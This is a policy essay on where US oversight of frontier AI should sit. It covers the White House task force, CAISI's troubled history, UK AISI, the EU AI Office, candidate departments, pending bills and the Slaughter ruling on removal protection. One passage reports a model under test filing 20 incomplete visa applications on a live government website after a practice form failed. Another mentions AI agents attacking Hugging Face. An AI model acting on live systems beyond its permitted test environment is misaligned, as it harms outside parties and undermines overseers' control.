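Trump named David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024. Sacks worked part-time, under rules that limited him to 130 days a year, and stayed at his investment firm. In a January 2025 executive order (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*), Trump directed Sacks and two other presidential advisers to review everything that departments had done under Biden's AI order, which Trump had revoked. The order also called for an action plan within 180 days.

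Sacks helped produce the plan almost exactly on time, in July 2025. It made more than 90 recommendations and assigned most of the work to departments. CAISI, for instance, was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. A central adviser is well suited to drafting a plan by a set date, since the task requires access to every department but no legal power over any company.

Sacks had less success against opponents outside the executive branch. He wanted to stop states from regulating AI, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump responded in December by ordering the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatening some states' federal funding. That was probably as far as the White House could go alone, because an executive order can't cancel a state law.

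Sacks's position also shows how the centre can be open to capture. Because he kept some investments, White House lawyers gave him waivers from conflict-of-interest rules, and critics questioned whether someone with stakes in technology companies should shape policy toward them. Sacks rejected the criticism and said he had sold many of his holdings. His views on regulation were known when Trump chose him, so his policies don't prove industry influence. But a part-time adviser with outside business and no Senate confirmation faces few of the checks that Barkow recommends for regulators.

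By October 2026, Ruberry (2026) was calling Sacks the "former AI czar" in *Trump unveils AI task force*, but Sacks had a seat on the body that took over the job.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three vice chairs: Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Ruberry also lists the vice president and the defence and treasury secretaries as members.

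The White House AI task force's main job is to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's proper responsibilities. Trump was not neutral beforehand. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that one aim was to avoid too much regulation. Kupor told Curi that innovation must not slow down and that fixed legislation could become obsolete almost immediately.

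The task force's membership makes it well placed, in principle, to settle disputes, but the members include people on both sides. Bessent, the treasury secretary, has favoured some oversight, while Sacks and Michael are wary of it, according to Curi. If the members can't agree, the decision will fall to Trump or his chief of staff, to whom the group reports, and the task force will have added a step to the process. All four of its leaders also have other full-time jobs, whereas Koskinen had no other job.

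At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the group asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three areas of risk. Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists these as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other research with both civilian and military uses, and the control of models and accountability for them. Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) reports that the group also set up working protocols and several committees at the meeting. Clayton and Cairncross run the working group on a voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. The officials did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

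The task force had already faced its first incident. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August, after a practice version of the form failed to load. The department processed none of them. The task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and the day after the meeting NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

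That is fast for any government, though the three agencies must have started drafting their guidance well before the meeting. Stan quotes the leaders as warning that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". But they did not say what would happen to a company that ignored them, and no law gave the task force the power to impose a penalty.

By mid-November it was trying persuasion instead. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes a meeting where the task force advised agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report serious incidents for 12 months. Michael was still designing the reporting system at that point. The liability limit resembles the 1998 law on Year 2000 disclosures, but advice from a task force is much weaker than an act of Congress because it can't bind a court or a state attorney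 general, and an agency can drop it when the White House changes its mind. A company's lawyers may well advise waiting for firmer protection.

The most concrete result came on 3 December, when the White House published dates for the September accord. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that by 31 December each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to convene an independent board committee that will review compliance. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

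Getting six rival companies to accept the same dates is an achievement that CAISI could not easily have managed from inside Commerce. But the dates cover hiring people and writing plans, which a company can do without making a model any safer. They also all fall before the task force's 120 days run out, so the task force can check that the companies have hired auditors, but it may have ended by the time the auditors report their findings.

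The Federal Trade Commission could help enforce the pledges. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might face a case. The commission would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which could be difficult, and Ferguson would have to be willing to bring the case against a company whose cooperation his own task force was trying to keep.

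### Work that suits the centre

A central office is a good place for work with an end date. The Year 2000 council, Sacks's action plan and the Frontier AI Taskforce all had end dates, and none needed to outlast its patron's interest. A central office is also the right place to decide which department leads when two want the job or neither does, and to bring the right people together in the first hours of an emergency. A small staff is an advantage for these tasks, because a coordinator that runs its own programmes becomes another rival to the departments.

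Testing is a poor fit for a White House office. It needs dozens of specialists who compare this year's models with last year's, and they would have to rebuild their team each time a new president reorganised the White House. Their findings would also reach the public, if at all, through the officials with the most to lose from bad results. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes concern about independence when CAISI's staff began reporting informally to a White House office. Moving the whole unit there would make the problem worse.

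A president's office also rarely has time for the open debate that standards need, and it has no enforcement powers. The case is less clear for collecting incident reports, since companies might respond faster to the White House than to a department. But reports are useful mainly in bulk, when an analyst can see the same failure at three companies over two years. A task force with a 120-day deadline can design the reporting system, but should then hand it to a permanent body.

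Governments can make a coordinator more likely to last by giving it a full-time head confirmed by the legislature, its own budget line and the right to review departments' spending plans. The National Cyber Director has all of these but can't order a company to fix its software. An AI coordinator would have the same limitation, so it would need a department or agency with the staff and legal powers to carry out its decisions. Clayton's group could settle which one by February, while most of the people who disagree about it are meeting together.

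## A unit inside a department

A line department already has a budget, a payroll, lawyers and secure buildings, which a coordinating office has to borrow, so a new unit inside it can start work without waiting for a law. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, in November 2023 and put it inside NIST. Within a year, and with no statute of its own, the institute was testing a new version of Anthropic's Claude before its release.

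Departments can also put their existing legal powers to new uses. In October 2023 Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. The department could require these reports because the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, already let the government require information from industry. But the requirement ended when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

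A department also gives the unit a cabinet member who can defend its budget and take its warnings to the president. This helps less if the unit is small. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, less than 1% of NIST's budget. NIST itself competes with the census, the weather service and trade disputes for the commerce secretary's attention. Commerce formally decided to block Mythos and Fable, but Transformer lists the secretary, Howard Lutnick, as one of the less influential people in the argument.

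### Goals that are hard to measure

A department that promotes an industry may neglect its safety unit even if nobody intends to. Eric Biber's *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) explains why. Politicians and voters reward results they can see, so when two goals compete for the same staff or money, managers put more effort into the one that is easier to measure.

Suppose a department has 100 staff to divide between promoting AI companies and testing their models. Let the public value of each job be the square root of the number of people doing it, so that each extra person adds a little less. With *g* people on promotion and *s* on testing, the public gets √*g* + √*s*, which is highest with 50 on each. But voters might notice all of the benefit from promotion and only half of the benefit from testing, since much of the benefit from testing is accidents that never happen. A minister who wants credit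 would then maximise √*g* + ½√*s* by putting 80 people on promotion and 20 on testing.

The public loses only about 5% of the total benefit in this example, so giving a department two missions does not always do serious harm. But if voters noticed only a tenth of the safety benefit, the minister would put 99 people on growth and one on safety, and the public would lose about 23%.

The problem is milder when the goals are compatible. A bank may be more willing to buy a model that the government has tested, so good testing could help Commerce promote American AI. The goals conflict when a test finds a serious flaw just before an important American release.

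Commerce promotes the AI industry's growth. Its National AI Center connects AI companies with federal agencies that might buy their products, as Smith (2026) describes in *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*. The conflict between promotion and oversight also exists within CAISI, which tests American models but must also defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

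The obvious remedy, splitting the agency, still requires someone to settle the conflict between the two new agencies. Biber also considers giving another agency a formal say in decisions that affect the neglected goal. For example, the Forest Service must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service before it approves logging that could harm an endangered species. Congress could similarly require Commerce to consult an outside body, and to answer its objections in writing, before overruling a CAISI finding.

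### CAISI from 2023 to 2026

The institute started small, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to their models before and after release. By the end of that year, it and UK AISI had jointly tested Anthropic's new Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published reports that named both models.

The AI Safety Institute's position weakened after Trump took office. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and the US delegation to an AI summit in Paris that month did not include the institute. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that officials were planning a new name that would keep the word "safety". The name Lutnick announced on 3 June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropped the word. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship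 and regulations", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre stayed in NIST and kept its work on testing and guidance, but with more emphasis on AI's commercial potential. Later that year the centre published critical evaluations of Chinese models, work the administration was unlikely to object to.

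In 2026 the White House began to intervene directly in CAISI. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April, and the White House removed him four days into the job. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May, Commerce deleted, without explanation, part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

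In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. NIST's site still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so the halt may have come late in the month or allowed some assessments of Chinese models.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, left at around the same time, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong. The head of NIST then took on the director's job. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, ABC News reported, and OpenAI was urging policymakers to give the centre more money. In October the administration renamed the centre CAISSI, replacing "AI" with Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", but its list of duties stayed much the same.

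Biber's argument helps explain CAISI's small budget and its advocacy for industry, but it doesn't explain most of what happened in 2026. A department that cared only about growth would have had little reason to part with a director after four days. The White House wanted him gone, and it could have removed the head of a similar unit in any other department.

### UK AISI

UK AISI also sits in a department that promotes technology companies, and it has done much better. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and dropped its work on bias and freedom of speech. In the same announcement, the government said it would work with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. So one department was responsible for both testing Anthropic's models and finding uses for them, much as Commerce was in Washington.

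CAISI has much less money than UK AISI. ABC News puts CAISI's $10 million budget at about one eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer puts CAISI's funding at $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

Neither unit can force a company to hand over a model. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given UK AISI access to their models before release, despite their promises to Sunak. Access improved later, probably because the institute found flaws that the companies wanted to know about.

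It also became more open about its results. The first, in May 2024, covered five models but identified them only by colours, such as Red and Purple. Within months it was naming the models in its joint reports with the American institute. In December 2025 it published a report on trends across more than 30 models it had tested over two years. It gives away its testing software so that outsiders can run similar tests.

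UK AISI's staff have close links with the rest of the government. Transformer notes that the institute feeds its findings into regulators' work and collaborates with the National Cyber Security Centre. The interim director who took over in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency.

Both units sit inside the same kind of department, so something else must explain most of the difference between them. UK AISI began with a prime minister's backing and £100 million, and the next government kept funding it. Most of the companies it tests are American, so an embarrassing finding does less political damage to British ministers than it would to a US commerce secretary. CAISI began under a president whose AI policy his successor rejected, and it tests companies whose executives and investors can call the White House.

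UK AISI has also been lucky that no government has yet been hostile to it. It has no basis in statute, so a technology secretary could replace its director or stop its reports without asking parliament. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but in 2026 the institute still had no regulatory powers.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024 inside the directorate-general for digital policy, roughly the Commission's equivalent of a technology ministry. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, gives the Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose models, and the office carries out the enforcement. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents from developers and evaluate their models, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious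 risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers cannot end the AI Office's access to their models by leaving an agreement, because the Commission can fine a company that refuses to let it evaluate a model. The office therefore has less reason than CAISI or UK AISI to keep quiet about an embarrassing result.

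But the AI Office also has two missions. Some of its units support AI research and help European companies adopt the technology, while others check compliance and study safety. In 2025 it had about 125 staff for both. The AI Act partly guards against neglect by setting up a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the office to a dangerous model. The office has to consider the warning. The panel is similar to the outside check Biber discusses, though the scientists can't make the Commission act.

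The office could face political pressure too. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based, and American officials have repeatedly attacked European rules on technology companies. A commissioner who fears new tariffs might hesitate to approve a large fine. By December 2026 the office had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to tell whether this was happening.

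### Four possible American hosts

| Host | Main mission | Relevant skills | Secrecy | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Economic growth and trade | CAISI's testers and NIST's standards experts | Mostly open; CAISI leads unclassified tests | Export controls |
| Energy | Nuclear weapons, energy and science | National laboratories and supercomputers | High | Controls nuclear weapons information, but not AI models in general |
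| Homeland Security | Terrorism, borders and disasters | CISA's work with infrastructure operators | Medium | Very little |
| NSA | Foreign intelligence and the security of secret networks | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Very high | None |

Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, gave the NSA its role and treats frontier AI mainly as a cybersecurity problem. The order moved federal policy away from broader safety concerns, according to a Congressional Research Service report summarised by Legis1 (2026). In addition to providing for voluntary reviews of new models, it told the NSA, the Treasury, CISA and the National Cyber Director to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) explains that the clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and distribute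 fixes.

The NSA is well suited to judging whether a model can break into computers, and it can compare the model's methods with those of foreign spies. But it breaks into computers itself, so it has a reason to keep some software flaws secret. WannaCry, a 2017 attack that disrupted British hospitals, used a tool that hackers had stolen from the NSA. The agency had reportedly known about the Windows flaw that the tool exploited for years before it warned Microsoft. It might also want to use a model that is very good at hacking.

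The NSA's involvement in standards has caused trouble before. NIST approved a method of generating random numbers for encryption that the NSA had promoted, then withdrew it in 2014 after leaked documents suggested the NSA had deliberately weakened it. Companies and foreign governments might refuse to rely on AI tests if they suspected the NSA was shaping them for its own purposes.

The NSA also has no power to stop an American company from releasing a model, and the June order did not change that.

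The Energy Department can keep secrets while employing civilian scientists. Its 17 national laboratories include the ones that design nuclear weapons, and its supercomputers could run demanding tests. Transformer reports that some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI there, or to the State Department or the Pentagon, because Commerce's growth mission could conflict with safety. But Energy has a similar conflict. Since November 2025 it has run the Genesis Mission, a presidential programme that works with AI companies to speed up research. The department's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had to give up regulating nuclear power because it was also promoting it.

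In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the largest models would have to let the department test those models, and a company that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The energy secretary would have to use the results to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, but the bill does not set a safety standard that a model has to pass. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

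Another bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The department already handles emergencies, and CISA knows the companies that run power grids and hospitals. But CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and few of those who remain could tell whether a model was dangerous. It would probably have to rely on CAISI's tests, so the power to act and the technical knowledge would again be in different departments.

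Commerce has both the testers and a law it has already used in an emergency, although they are in separate bureaus. The other three would have to build a new testing team or persuade CAISI's specialists to move. These are good reasons to leave CAISI where it is for now, but the department would still have an interest in selling American AI.

### Proposals to keep the work in Commerce

Most of the main proposals in 2026 kept oversight in the Commerce Department. None of the bills in the table had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before 3 January 2027 will expire.

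| Proposal | Host | Head | Main power | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Commerce, inside NIST | Director; the secretary appoints | Voluntary tests | House committee approved it in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Commerce, outside NIST | Director; the secretary appoints | Licenses auditors and receives incident reports | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce | Under secretary; the secretary appoints | Writes rules and licenses auditors; the secretary can suspend models | In House committees |
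| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Commerce, in a new Office of AI Security | Assistant secretary; the Senate confirms | Depends on the final text | Sponsor's summary, November 2026 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy | Energy secretary | Compulsory tests | In Senate committee |
| Shutdown bill | Homeland Security | Homeland security secretary | Can order a shutdown | Introduced |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Commerce or another department | Director reporting to a cabinet member | Compulsory tests, without power to block | Company proposal, June 2026 |

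The AI Security and Innovation Act would change CAISI least. It would write the centre into law, rename it again, and authorise $20 million a year. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the money "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it.

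The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would keep tests voluntary and give the director no power to make or enforce rules. CAISI could not publish information from a company without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company. These protections would encourage companies to share information, but an enforcement agency that learned of a dangerous flaw through CAISI would need to get the evidence from another source. The law would expire after five years, around the age when American government bodies have been most likely to close.

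Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a much stronger CAISI in a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let the centre charge fees and pay some experts above the normal federal scale, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. CAISI would license private auditors, and developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one. Developers would have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger.

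The draft would also let state attorneys general enforce these rules, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure", according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. This would be a useful safeguard against a passive commerce secretary. But the draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Transformer judged that the provision had left the draft with almost no chance of passing.

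Obernolte and Trahan put their proposals for frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It would give the commerce secretary the emergency power that the US lacks, to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last up to 90 days, and each renewal would require new findings. Companies could challenge an order at a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify it, and then in court. Those that disobeyed an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day.

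No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. That would make clear who decides in an emergency, but it would also give the decision to a secretary whose department promotes the industry. The auditors are a partial check, because any auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary, but the secretary could still do nothing.

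The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), was much weaker on the office that would do the daily work. It gave most of the duties to a new under secretary for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint, but created the post in one line of its definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill gave the under secretary no budget or hiring powers and did not mention CAISI. Yet the under secretary would have had 180 days to write three sets of rules. The under secretary could raise the thresholds that decide which models and companies the law covers but could not lower them, so the rules might not cover a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous.

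The bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, after the Hugging Face attack, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). The revision would create an Office of AI Security in Commerce under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. That fixes part of the July bill's weakness, because senators could question the nominee in public. The office would still need money and experienced testers, and CAISI is the obvious source of testers.

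OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would make CAISI a permanent civilian tester whose director reported to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. National security agencies would lend it staff and data, and it would have access to classified computers. This is a sensible answer to the argument for the NSA, since it would give the testers classified information without putting an intelligence agency in charge. OpenAI wanted compulsory tests to begin only after CAISI had enough skill and capacity, which is reasonable for a body with about 30 staff. But Congress would need to set a date or a clear standard for readiness. Otherwise, an underfunded CAISI could stay unready for years.

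### What a statute would have prevented

If the AI Security and Innovation Act had been law since 2025, a president could not have closed CAISI by executive order or formally moved it out of NIST. The Act would also have fixed CAISI's legal name, although a president can use a new name without changing the law, as Trump did with his order letting the Defense Department call itself the Department of War.

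Under the act, the commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term or removal protection, so the White House could have had Burns dismissed just as quickly. Senate confirmation would not have prevented the dismissal either. It would have given senators some say over his replacement, but it might also have left the post empty for longer after Fall resigned.

Commerce could still have deleted the testing agreements from its website, because the bill does not require it to publish them. The halt to published assessments would also have been legal, because the bill allows the director to publish evaluations but does not require it. A director who could be fired at any time would probably not defy the White House. The bill does require an annual report to Congress on the centre's budget, goals and staff shortages, so legislators would have had an official account of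 some of its problems.

The act might have helped most in the dispute over Mythos. The White House would have had to include CAISI's director in its meetings on AI policy, and the director could have sent assessments directly to the National Security Council. These provisions would have made CAISI's evidence harder to overlook, though officials could still have rejected it.

Congress has given stronger protection to other units inside departments. The Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistics office, can publish its technical reports without approval of their substance from anyone else in the government. A similar rule would let CAISI publish its test results after a developer has had time to fix any dangerous flaw. But a legal right to publish doesn't help much without staff. In 2025 the statistics office lost more than 100 people and cancelled its international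 outlook for the year.

A fixed publication schedule could help too. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a unit of the Labor Department, hours after the bureau reported weak job figures. She had a four-year term but no legal protection from dismissal. The bureau still published the next month's figures on the scheduled date. CAISI had no such schedule, so the public had no missed deadline to notice when the administration stopped its assessments in June 2026.

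## An independent agency

CAISI's director lasted four days in April 2026 because officials above him could dismiss him at will. For more than a century, Congress's standard way to prevent such dismissals was to create a separate agency whose leaders the president could dismiss only for stated causes. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution forbids this protection for leaders of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and its reasoning applies to almost any agency that enforces the law. An American AI agency could still have its own statute, income and staff, but the president could probably dismiss its leaders at will.

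### The features of independence

Removal protection, which lawyers often treat as the definition of an independent agency, is one of several features that limit politicians' control over an agency. Fixed terms let leaders stay on after the president who chose them has left. Party-balance rules limit how many seats on a commission one party can hold. An agency with its own income depends less on Congress each year, and one with its own lawyers can go to court without the Justice Department's agreement. Some agencies can also issue rules without first sending them to the White House budget office, which reviews most departments' rules for cost and consistency with the president's policies.

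Agencies combine these features in different ways. Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, read the statutes of 81 federal agencies and found removal protection in only 23. All 23 had leaders with fixed terms, but so did about half of the other 58. Nineteen of the 23 had a board or commission, and four had a single head. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which almost everyone calls independent, had no removal clause. Datla and Revesz concluded that agencies lie on a spectrum of independence, and that a president may do anything to an agency that the Constitution allows and no statute forbids.

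In *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, Selin (2015) measured 50 features of 321 agencies and bureaus. A 2013 version of the paper sorted the features into limits on who can hold the top jobs and limits on politicians' power to review agency decisions. An agency can score well on one and badly on the other. For example, six bureaus inside ordinary departments had leaders with removal protection, while a commission with well-protected members might still have to clear its budget with the White House. Selin found that limits on review affect how much influence presidents and Congress have, which scholars who focus on removal tend to miss. Limits on review matter more now that removal protection has largely gone.

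### Trump v. Slaughter

The FTC has five seats, and its members serve seven-year terms. By law, a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and precedent favored her. The Supreme Court had upheld the same clause for the same agency in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), on the theory that the FTC acted partly like a legislature and partly like a court and had no executive power.

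On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution grants "the executive Power" to one president, so officials who carry out the law are using the president's power. Voters can hold the president responsible for those officials, he argued, only if the president can dismiss them. He found support in a 1789 debate in the first Congress and in a 1926 case about a postmaster. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases against companies and sues them in federal court, and the majority held that all three are executive work. Roberts also doubted that protecting officials from removal keeps politics out of an agency's decisions, since it may only make the agency more obedient to Congress.

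Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress and presidents had been creating such agencies together since 1887. She added that Congress had given them wide powers on the understanding that no president would control them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, took this last point seriously and asked whether Congress would have handed over so much power if it had known presidents would end up with it. Taking the power back would probably require a two-thirds vote in both houses, because a president could veto the bill. Legislators who want an AI agency that can block a model should therefore assume they are giving this power to every future president.

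On the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. Trump had tried to remove one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. The justices voted five to four to let her stay in office while her case continued. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* (2026), the Court said Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence and a chance to answer it. It also said Congress may protect the Federal Reserve's governors because the bank follows the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses kept out of the president's control.

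Sotomayor asked why only monetary policy deserves this treatment. Supporters of an AI agency could say that a president facing an election might be as tempted to approve a risky model as to cut interest rates. But the Court based its exception on history, and no early Congress created anything like an AI regulator.

### What survives the ruling

| Feature | Status after June 2026 | What a president can still do |
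|---|---|---|
| Removal protection | Invalid for the FTC and probably for any agency that makes rules, judges cases or sues | Dismiss leaders without giving a reason |
| Fixed terms | Lawful | End a term early |
| Party balance | The Court did not rule on it | Dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty |
| Own budget | Lawful | Choose a head who declines to collect or spend the money |
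| Own lawyers | Lawful | Dismiss a head who brings an unwelcome case |
| Freedom from central review of rules | Congress can grant it by statute | Order a review wherever no statute forbids one |

Removal protection may survive for a body with very limited powers. The Supreme Court accepted that an agency with no executive power need not follow the new rule, and it contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". The leaders of a body that only tested models and reported the results to Congress might therefore be protected from removal. No court has decided such a case, and protection would be harder to defend if companies had to submit to the tests.

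The justices also left open whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a department head or another senior official, from being fired without cause. CAISI's director would probably be an inferior officer. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) warns that the ruling raises doubts about older cases that allowed such protection. *A President Unbound*, in the *California Law Review*, argues that the Court effectively overruled more than the one precedent it named.

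Fixed terms still limit how long a leader can serve without facing the Senate again, but they no longer protect the leader from being removed sooner. Party-balance requirements have weakened even more. By June 2026 the FTC had two members, both Republicans.

Congress could restore some of the value of party balance with voting rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. Suppose an AI commission has five seats, no party can hold more than three, and every decision needs four votes. The three members from the president's party then need at least one vote from the other party. If the president dismisses both of the other party's members, the commission cannot make any decisions.

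If companies need a licence before they release a model, a commission without a quorum stops all releases, which gives the president a strong reason to fill the empty seats. The president has less reason to do so if companies may release a model unless the commission objects, because dismissing two commissioners then ends oversight without stopping releases. The Federal Election Commission, which needs four votes to act, could not penalise anyone after it lost its quorum in 2025. Congress would probably hesitate to let a delayed appointment halt the whole AI industry, so it might well choose the weaker rule.

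A separate budget still protects an agency from legislators who want to cut its funding, although an appointee can refuse the money, as the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did in 2025. In February 2025 Trump also ordered independent agencies to send their important rules to the White House for review and to follow the president's and attorney general's reading of the law. Congress could exempt an AI agency from the review, but a head whom the president can fire at any time may submit the drafts anyway.

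Procedures are probably the most valuable thing left. A law can require an agency to publish a proposed rule, answer comments, explain its decisions and release its test results by a fixed date. Those duties bind a president's loyal appointee as much as anyone else, and a company or a citizens' group may be able to enforce them in court.

### Three proposals

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed a new federal agency for AI, modelled on those that regulate nuclear power or energy. The two models are quite different. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stands outside every department, and nobody may build or run a commercial reactor without its licence. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission sits inside the Energy Department, but the energy secretary cannot overrule its decisions. The secretary can propose a rule and set a deadline for the commission to act on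 it, and did so in October 2025 to speed up data centres' connections to the grid. An AI regulator set up in this way could use a department's buildings and laboratories without the secretary having the final say. Sotomayor listed both commissions among those the ruling is likely to turn into ordinary executive agencies.

ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) contains a more detailed plan. ControlAI is a non-profit that considers AI smarter than humans too dangerous to build. Its plan would move CAISI out of Commerce and make it a regulator led by a commission like the SEC's, with staggered terms and a near-even split between the parties. Fees from AI companies could pay for it. Developers would need a licence to train a model using more than 10^25 computing operations, and another to build applications on a licensed model. An expert board could order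 a dangerous system to be shut down.

Data centres would need their own licence if they could perform more than 10^17 operations a second. A centre at that limit would take 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to reach the training threshold of 10^25 operations, so the rule would cover many centres far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, can reach the limit at full speed. A regulator that started with a few dozen staff could spend most of its time on data centres that pose little risk, unless it raised the limit.

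ControlAI wrote its plan more than a year before *Slaughter*, when party balance and staggered terms offered more protection. ControlAI also conceded that moving CAISI has drawbacks as well as benefits, and that leaving it in Commerce or putting it in Energy or Homeland Security could work.

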